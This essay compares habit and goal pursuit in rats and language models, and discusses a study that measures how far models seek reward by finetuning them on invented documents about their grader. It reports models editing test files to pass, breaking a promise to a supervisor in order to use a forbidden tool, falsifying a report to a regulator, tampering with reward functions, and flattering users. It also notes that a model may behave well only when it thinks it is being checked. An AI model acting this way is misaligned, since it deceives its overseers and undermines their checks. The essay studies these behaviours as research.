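A speaker may intend the first reading of the sentence while her audience understands the third. This is likely if the prevalent psychological theory of how people explain actions is right. *The practical other* describes it as the view that people reason that an agent will perform an act if the agent wants an event and believes the act will cause it. "In order to win approval" supplies the event and the act, so a listener has only to infer the desire and the belief. The theory has rivals, and it concerns how people understand one another, so it is indirect evidence about how they understand sentences about software.

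Skinner wanted to replace everyday psychological terms because he assumed they refer to inner causes. *Psychological Categories in Behavior Analysis* (2017) disputes that assumption, drawing on the philosopher Gilbert Ryle. When we call someone vain, we may only mean that he tends to do certain things in certain circumstances, not that an inner event produces each of them. "In order to" might work the same way. Saying that someone flatters in order to win approval would then mean that he tends to do whatever wins approval, which is a weaker claim than the one about inner causes that Skinner feared, but a stronger one than that he tends to flatter.

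Experts can also slide from one reading to the other. Leising and Stahlman quote Russell Church, a psychologist who studied how rats judge time, on his group's "internal clock." The clock was only a metaphor at first, but as the researchers looked for its properties and found some, they came to believe it existed. Church may have been right, since discovering something's properties is one way to find out that it is real. But a research group that starts by saying its model "wants approval" as shorthand could come to believe it literally without noticing, and on weaker evidence.

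Treating purpose-talk as evidence of a goal can lead to wrong predictions. A manager who reads that a model flatters users in order to win approval might conclude that it will also hide its errors from them. That worry is reasonable if the model aims at approval, but it doesn't follow from graders having rewarded compliments, unless they also rewarded hiding errors or the habit happened to spread. It is also a mistake to conclude that a model can't be pursuing anything because its behavior is "only a trained habit", since training may have strengthened a policy that pursues a goal.

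Behaviorist Book Club suggests that clinicians add a clause to every purpose phrase in their notes, naming the reinforcer that maintained the behavior. One of its examples is a girl who completes her math sheet to earn her iPad. The added clause may help colleagues with the same training, but it is less likely to help a general reader, who could take "because approval reinforced it" to mean that an AI model liked the approval.

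An experiment could measure how often this happens. Researchers would give some people the short sentence and others one of the four longer versions, then ask everyone what the model will do with a user who dislikes compliments. Those who expect it to switch to criticism probably took the sentence to mean that the model aims at approval. Developers who only want to report a training history can say that raters' approval made the model flatter people more often, which is a few words longer but doesn't suggest that the model wants approval.

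## How can a habit be told from the pursuit of a goal?

A rat that presses a lever out of habit and a rat that presses it to get food may press equally often, and both may have earned the same pellets in the same box. To tell them apart, an experimenter has to change something that affects a rat pressing for food but not one pressing out of habit. Two psychologists at Cambridge worked out how to do this around 1980, and AI researchers have recently tried something similar with language models.

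### Rats that no longer wanted their food

Adams and Dickinson (1981), in *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, trained hungry rats to press a lever for one type of food and gave them a second type regardless of what they did. The researchers then taught one group to dislike the food they had pressed for, and a control group to dislike the free food. Experimenters usually do this by making a rat feel sick with lithium chloride after it eats the food. Finally, the rats could press the lever again, but no food arrived.

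The rats that had come to dislike the lever's food pressed less than the control rats. In this test, called outcome devaluation, psychologists lower the worth of an outcome and then check whether the behavior falls before any new training. According to *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* (de Wit, Kindt and colleagues, 2018), the rats had to know that pressing produced that food, and they had to judge the food by what they wanted now when deciding whether to press. If the sight of the lever had triggered pressing by itself, disliking the food would have made no difference.

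The control group had also learned to dislike something, so a general loss of appetite or a lasting fear of the experimenter would have affected both groups equally. Adams and Dickinson confirmed in later tests that the two aversions were about equally strong.

It also matters that the test leaves out the food. If disliked pellets had arrived, the rats could have learned during the test that pressing now brought something nasty, and pressed less for that reason. *Stimulus control of habits* reports an experiment in which rats with an aversion to sugar pellets pressed as much as healthy rats while no pellets came, but less than them once the pellets returned. Anyone who had tested them only with pellets would have wrongly concluded that they had been pressing to get sugar all along.

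On an older view of learning, food strengthens the connection between the lever and the press without becoming part of what the rat learns. The policy-gradient rule works this way, since reward sets the size of the change in the weights and then plays no further role. Adams and Dickinson's result counts against that view for rats. The aversion is also part of each rat's history, as a follower of Skinner could point out, but the rat acquired it by eating, and it can change the pressing only if something in the rat connects the lever with that particular food.

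### Does practice turn an action into a habit?

Dickinson's group later reported that rats given much more training fail the test and keep pressing for food they have learned to dislike. Many psychologists concluded that behavior begins as the pursuit of a goal and becomes a habit through repetition. This is not settled, although *Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related* presents it that way. Rescorla and Colwill (1985) reported the opposite in *Instrumental responding remains sensitive to reinforcer devaluation after extensive training*. *Expected Value of Control and the Motivational Control of Habitual Action* notes that many studies found no habit even after long training.

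Some of the disagreement may come from how the rats earned their food. When food comes after every few presses, so that pressing faster earns more, rats tend to stay sensitive to the food's value. When food becomes available only after some time has passed, so that extra presses gain little, they form habits more readily. Individual rats also differ. In *On the interrelation between alcohol addiction–like behaviors in rats*, rats that had worked for alcohol for at least 100 sessions still pressed less, as a group, after drinking their fill. But between the tests at 50 and 100 sessions, some became less sensitive to having drunk beforehand and others became more sensitive, although all were on the same training schedule.

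Results with people are weaker still. In 2009, one team found that people who had spent three days practicing pressing keys for snacks kept pressing for a snack they had just eaten too much of, while people with one day of practice cut back. De Wit and colleagues failed in five attempts to show that extra practice creates habits. In one experiment, people pressed a foot pedal to prevent a shock to the wrist. After either 2 or 33 practice trials with each warning signal, the researchers disconnected the electrodes on one wrist and told the person that no more shocks would come there. Extra practice didn't make people more likely to keep pressing the pedal that was now useless.

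Two other teams also failed to reproduce the snack result, and suggested that the task creates habits so quickly that a single day is enough. Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026), in *The evaluation of devaluation*, propose a simpler explanation: people who are full may still want the snack for later, so they keep pressing for it. The researchers therefore replaced the snacks with money and devalued one outcome by making it cost the participant money. Among 107 students, three days of practice made them no more habitual than one day did. When one outcome began to cost them money, 71 of the students cut back sharply on it. The rest tended to still rate that outcome as fairly pleasant, so the devaluation had apparently worked less well on them.

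Pressing less for a devalued food is good evidence that an animal or a person is pursuing a goal, because a habit gives no reason to press less. Continuing to press is weaker evidence of a habit, because the experimenter may not have lowered the outcome's worth, or may have lowered the worth of the wrong outcome. Similar tests on language models have the same problem.

### Two networks and a swap of payoffs

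Researchers can completely control an artificial network's reinforcement history, but the same history can still produce different kinds of policy. Critics of Turner's argument that reward isn't automatically a model's aim have used the example of a network that repeatedly chooses between two buttons. Only the left button gives reward, and training by the policy-gradient rule soon makes the network choose it almost every time.

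Suppose the network has no memory and chooses left 95 percent of the time. Its designers freeze the weights and then swap the payoffs, so that only the right button pays. The network keeps choosing left 95 percent of the time, no matter how long it earns almost nothing. If the designers resume training with a step size of 1 and a baseline of 0, the weights change only when the network presses right, because pressing left earns nothing. The network needs four right presses before it chooses right more often than left, which takes about 35 tries on average.

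Now suppose the network is recurrent, meaning it carries information forward from one choice to the next, and the designers feed it a record of its own choices and payoffs. They train it with the same rule on a long series of choices in which the payoffs swap from time to time, then freeze its weights. When the payoffs swap again, the network presses the old button a few times, gets nothing, and changes to the other one. Because its weights are frozen, this adjustment happens in its memory.

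We can work out how quickly the choice of button should change. Suppose the better button gives a reward on 80 percent of presses and the worse one on 20 percent, and there is a 1 percent chance of a swap between any two presses. After a long run of rewards from the left button, the chance that left is still better is about 98.7 percent. One unrewarded press lowers it to about 94 percent, a second to 79 percent and a third to just under 50 percent. The best strategy is therefore to switch after three unrewarded presses in a row, and a recurrent network with enough training should come close to it.

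Even if the designers gave the network without memory the same training, including the swaps, it would still only drift toward whichever button had recently been rewarded. While the left button is rewarded, both networks press left, so we couldn't tell them apart from a log of presses and rewards in that period. We can therefore learn from a reinforcement history that training favored choosing the better button, but not whether the network will find the better button again after things change.

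The recurrent network's quick change of buttons is consistent with having the goal of getting reward, but it is also consistent with a simple fixed rule, "after three unrewarded presses, change buttons." The test also differs from Adams and Dickinson's, since the network sees the unrewarded presses during the test itself. A closer copy of their test would have each button produce a token of a different color, teach the network in a separate task that red tokens had become worthless, and check whether it avoided the button that produces them on its next choice.

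The 2022 CoinRun experiment is the best-known early attempt to separate a trained network's apparent goal from its habits. The agent ran past the coin after the experimenters moved it, so we can rule out that it was pursuing the coin. But it may not have been running right out of habit, because reaching the right-hand end could also have been its goal. To tell which, the experimenters would have had to block the usual route and see whether the agent looked for another.

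### Changing what a model believes about its grader

Developers can change a language model's beliefs about what wins approval and see whether its behavior changes too. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) did this to measure reward-seeking in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, a joint project of OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organization that tests AI models for deceptive behavior. They define reward-seeking as how far a model keeps track of its grader and lets its beliefs about what will score well guide what it does. Their "grader" includes a test or monitor that the model meets after training, as well as whatever scored it during training.

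Asking the model or reading its written reasoning isn't reliable enough. A model can act on a belief about its grader without mentioning it, and what it writes often doesn't match what it then does. Stating the grader's preferences in the prompt also fails, because capable models may recognize the statement as a test. In one transcript, a model treated the stated preference as a trap and followed the company's leadership instead.

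The researchers therefore changed the beliefs by finetuning. They had a language model write thousands of documents, such as news articles, internal memos and academic papers, set in a world where some invented fact was true. Then they trained the model being tested to predict this text, as in pretraining. The invented facts were about which harmless programming styles a grader rewarded, such as building a Python list with a compact one-line expression called a list comprehension or with a longer for-loop. The documents never described an AI model following the grader's preference, because the model being tested might then have imitated the example.

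Changing only a model's belief about the grader turned out to be uninformative. If a model learns that graders reward comprehensions and starts writing them, it may be trying to please the grader, or it may have inferred that users like comprehensions too. In a trial run, the researchers had trained a model to please OpenAI's leadership. When it read that European law required comprehensions, it reasoned that the leadership must support the law and started writing them.

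Each set of documents therefore described two parties with opposite preferences. The researchers finetuned one copy of the model on documents in which the grader, G, prefers a feature f, such as comprehensions, while another party, D, prefers the alternative, ¬f. They finetuned a second copy on documents with the preferences reversed. The grader gap is

R(G_f, D_¬f) − R(G_¬f, D_f)

where R is the share of answers that contain f from the copy trained on the documents in parentheses. If the first copy writes comprehensions in 90 percent of its answers and the second in 30 percent, the gap is 60 percentage points, and the model sides with the grader. A model that sided with D would have a negative gap. One that ignored both parties, or wrote comprehensions because it liked them, would have a gap of about zero, since its preference would affect both copies equally.

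Percentages can hide a large effect when a feature is already very common or very rare. For most comparisons, the researchers therefore used a version in log-odds:

Δ_f = logit R(G_f, D_¬f) − logit R(G_¬f, D_f), where logit p = ln(p / (1 − p))

They checked the method on models whose loyalties they knew. They trained three copies of gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, one to please users, one to please the grader and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short programming problems, the method identified the right party for all three. On three other sets of tasks, it still worked for the copies trained to please the grader and the leadership, but it slightly favored the grader for the copy trained to please users. The researchers attribute this to that copy's weak training. Their explanation is plausible, since the original model already leaned toward the grader, but that leaning also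 means that a small gap in the grader's favor is not strong evidence about a new model.

### The gap during o3's training

The main experiment used o3, a reasoning model that OpenAI released in 2025. Højmark and colleagues took four checkpoints, or saved copies of the model's weights, from a run of reinforcement learning aimed at its capabilities, before any safety training. They compared four parties in pairs: the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and, as a control, an invented European law. With six pairs, three style features and two directions, this took 36 finetuned copies of each checkpoint, or 144 in all.

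Across 14 sets of programming tasks, the average gap in the grader's favor rose from the early checkpoints to the late ones, whichever party the grader was up against. The gaps between the other parties changed comparatively little, so the model didn't simply become more obedient to any authority the documents described. The rise was clear on two of the four main sets of tasks but smaller and mixed on the other two, and the researchers don't know why.

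The researchers considered several other explanations for the rise, including that later checkpoints were just better at absorbing the documents or that they reasoned for longer, and concluded that none accounted for it. The steady gaps between the other parties don't rule out better absorption on their own. If o3 had leaned slightly toward the grader from the beginning, better recall would have made that preference more visible without affecting the other pairs. The researchers' conclusion is reassuring, but it rests on a single training run of a single model, and outsiders can't repeat the work because OpenAI hasn't released those checkpoints.

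The second experiment tested models that had learned to get high scores in ways their developers didn't intend, which researchers call reward hacking. Redwood Research, a nonprofit that works on AI safety, had trained gpt-oss-120b on programming tasks with a reward for passing the tests, and the model learned to edit the test files. On short programming problems, the average grader gap for comprehensions was 33 points for the original model and 86 for the reward hacker. In a second pair, based on the Chinese model Kimi K2.5, the gap was 2 points for the original and 15 for the reward hacker. Redwood's staff already had the impression that the Kimi model had learned the hacking less thoroughly, which fits these results.

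The rise to 86 points is probably the study's most interesting result about habits. A model could reward-hack out of a narrow habit. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), a shorter account, gives the example of a model that always adds a line telling the computer to skip difficult tests, without ever reasoning about reward. Such a habit gives the model no reason to care whether its grader likes comprehensions. Redwood's model had earned rewards for editing tests, a trick the documents didn't mention, yet it became far more responsive to what graders supposedly liked about programming style.

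### A promise to a supervisor

The researchers then replaced the style preferences with a choice between honesty and finishing a task. One set of documents said that the grader rewarded finishing the task at all costs, while OpenAI's leadership demanded honesty. The other set reversed this. In the test, the model needs a certain tool to complete a programming task, but a supervisor grants it access only if it promises never to use that tool. These are the rates at which it made the promise and then used the tool anyway, with the gaps that follow from them:

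| Checkpoint | Believed the grader rewards finishing | Believed the grader rewards honesty | Gap in points | Gap in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 | 0.7 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 | 4.2 |

The belief that the grader rewarded finishing roughly doubled the early checkpoint's odds of breaking its promise and multiplied the late checkpoint's odds by almost 70. Højmark and colleagues found a similar difference between the checkpoints in a second test, where the model faces bad consequences unless it falsifies a report to a regulator.

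The late checkpoint broke its promise about as often before the finetuning as it did after reading that graders reward finishing. Only documents saying the opposite changed its behavior much. One reading is that the late model already acted as if finishing was what counted, so the documents about finishing gave it no new information. The effect of the opposite documents is more worrying for developers than it looks, since a model that keeps its promises because it thinks graders check for honesty would pass a test of honesty. A developer couldn't tell from the score how the model would behave once it believed nobody was checking.

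### What the grader gap leaves open

The o3 checkpoints had received no safety training, so these figures don't describe the model that OpenAI released. Safety training might have reduced the gap, or it might have taught the model to behave well in situations that looked like tests, which would make the gap harder to find but no less concerning.

The finetuning also creates a new model. Højmark and colleagues draw conclusions about the original by assuming that the documents changed only the intended beliefs. The method found the right loyalties in most of the trained copies, which gives this assumption some support, but they didn't compare the models broadly before and after finetuning. Each reported rate comes from one finetuned copy. When they repeated one setting five times with an earlier version of the method, the final rates ranged only from 82 to 86 percent, but this probably understates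 the variation because the five sets of documents overlapped heavily. They had to adjust the method a good deal before it gave consistent results. If another model showed no gap, it might be indifferent to its grader, or the documents might not have changed its beliefs. Vázquez-Millán and colleagues found the same ambiguity with people and snacks.

Anthropic has found evidence that doesn't depend on finetuning with invented documents. Højmark and colleagues report that its researchers found internal activity in Claude Fable 5 that tracked whether an environment could be exploited for reward. When the researchers suppressed the model's representation of a grader, its behavior changed and its training reward fell. According to a reader's comment on the forum version of *Measuring reward seeking via contrastive belief updates*, Anthropic described the changes as mostly superficial habits of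 style and presentation. These findings support the idea that models represent their graders, but not that the representation governs everything they do.

Another limit is that a model's behavior under observation doesn't show why it seeks reward. It might value approval for its own sake, or seek it to achieve something else, such as avoiding changes to its weights. Either way, it would do what it believes the grader rewards, and Højmark and colleagues deliberately define reward-seeking to cover both cases. Redwood Research argues in *Fitness-Seekers* that other, similar motivations are at least as plausible as caring about reward itself and carry different risks.

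Outcome devaluation suggests a partial test. The documents in this study changed the model's beliefs about which behavior wins approval, whereas Adams and Dickinson left the link between pressing and food alone and changed how much the food was worth. The equivalent would be to finetune a model on documents saying that the company deletes a certain grader's scores without anyone reading or using them. A model that seeks approval only to avoid retraining would then have no reason to please that grader, and its gap should shrink. If the gap stayed the same, the model might value approval itself, defer to anything called a grader out of habit, or not believe the documents.

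### Is reward hacking evidence that reward is the aim?

Many people took the spread of reward hacking as proof that Turner had been wrong in 2022. He has since replied that the phrase covers two different things. A model might try to increase the reward signal for its own sake, for instance by rewriting the program that calculates it. Or it might produce a high-scoring answer in an unintended way, such as by writing code that returns the expected test results without doing the calculation. Turner's argument was about the first, and he thinks almost everything developers have observed is the second.

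His main evidence is an experiment in which Anthropic rewarded a model for increasingly serious ways of gaming its tasks, then gave it the chance to change its own reward function. The model did so in 8 of 33,000 trials. This suggests that it had little tendency to pursue the reward signal itself. But the low number is weaker evidence than it seems, because a model might also leave the reward function alone if other training had discouraged tampering or if it rarely noticed the opportunity.

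Turner also doubts that a model's written reasoning can settle the question. A model that writes "to get higher reward, I should do X" might be using "reward" loosely to mean doing well, or repeating the way AI systems talk in its training text. It might also want reward, either as a means to something else or for its own sake. This caution seems right, and it is one reason to prefer an experiment that changes a model's beliefs and measures its behavior.

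In 2022 he argued that a model would have to start caring about reward early in reinforcement learning to make it a main goal, and that it couldn't because it wouldn't yet know what reward was. He was imagining something like a robot that starts from nothing. But a language model has read about reward, graders and reinforcement learning during pretraining, so reinforcement can strengthen thoughts about reward that are already there. He now thinks models are more likely to pursue reward directly than he did then, partly for this reason and partly because they have read so many stories in which clever AI systems do this. He still expects that ordinary reinforcement learning won't produce such a model by itself.

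Turner has said what would prove him wrong. When a model can't both complete the task and get more reward, it would have to choose the reward more than 70 percent of the time across varied tasks. It would have to learn this from ordinary reinforcement learning, without instructions to seek reward, and it would have to interfere with the reward signal itself. The o3 results don't meet these conditions, because the late checkpoint followed what it believed about the grader but didn't tamper with anything. In one transcript, which comes close to the first condition, a user asks for an odd number, a stray block of text describes a grader that rewards even ones, and the model answers 4. The researchers chose that example for its clarity, so it doesn't show how often this happens.

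Turner's main point still holds, since we can't infer from a record of reward that a model wants reward. His examples of pizza and trash cans, however, may have encouraged too much confidence that models would ignore their graders. The late o3 checkpoint apparently kept track of its grader and changed its behavior accordingly, which can cause trouble even if the model doesn't care about the reward signal itself.

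### Is it only rule-following?

Behavior analysts have an answer to experiments like these. Skinner distinguished behavior shaped by its consequences from behavior that follows rules, such as the driver's use of a map, but he thought that rule-following also depends on reinforcement. In *Contingencies of Reinforcement*, he treated rules, advice and warnings as discriminative stimuli that describe contingencies, and he argued that people follow them because doing so has been reinforced. A child who avoids injury by heeding warnings about a hot stove, a wasp and thin ice may come to heed warnings about things she has never encountered.

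On this account, o3 had learned to do what would score well according to descriptions of graders. Reinforcement learning on programming tasks gives a model many chances to learn this, since the tasks often include a statement of what an answer must do to pass. The invented documents then supplied a new statement of the same kind, and the model followed it. This would explain why the gap grew during training, and why it grew only for the grader, since acting on statements about European law had never brought the model any reward. The same reader of the forum post suggested a related explanation, in which pretraining gives a model concepts such as tests and evaluators, and reinforcement learning strengthens them wherever they help to produce answers that score well.

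The account fits the style and honesty experiments well, because the documents nearly described the act itself. The style documents described graders that reward comprehensions, and the model wrote comprehensions. The honesty documents described an agent that earns a reward by secretly violating a constraint that blocks its task, and the test presented a very similar situation. The model had to work out very little for itself about how to please the grader.

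Redwood's reward hackers are harder to explain this way. Their training rewarded them for editing test files, not for following statements about programming style. If it also made them more responsive to such statements, it must have reinforced a quite general behavior, something like doing whatever the model believes its grader will reward. A behavior analyst can call this a broad operant. But a model that represents what its grader rewards, and adjusts its answers to match, comes close to having a goal in the ordinary sense. The behaviorist may be right about where the disposition came from, but that doesn't show that it isn't the pursuit of a goal.

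The account also risks being unfalsifiable, because whether or not a model follows a statement, one can say afterward that its training did or didn't reinforce rule-following. Chomsky objected to Skinner's use of "reinforcement" for much the same reason. To avoid this, a behavior analyst would have to predict from a model's training which statements it will follow.

A case in which the rule is false would separate the two explanations better. Suppose documents have convinced a model that its grader prefers single quotation marks, but the model runs the grader on its code before submitting and sees that single quotation marks lose points. A model that had merely learned to follow statements about graders might keep using them, while a model pursuing a high score should switch. A behavior analyst could still explain the switch by saying that training had reinforced paying attention to test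 results, so the documents might have to describe an entirely unfamiliar way of finding out the score.

The same kind of experiment could test whether a model flatters people because it aims at approval. One of the study's authors, replying to a question on the forum, thought the method could measure sycophancy. Researchers could finetune one copy of the model on documents saying that raters reward praise while users want blunt criticism, and a second copy on documents saying that raters reward blunt criticism while users want praise. If both copies kept praising bad poems, and the researchers could show that both had absorbed the documents, the flattery would look like a habit. If the second copy became blunt, even though it believed the poets wanted praise, that would be good evidence that it aimed at its raters' approval.
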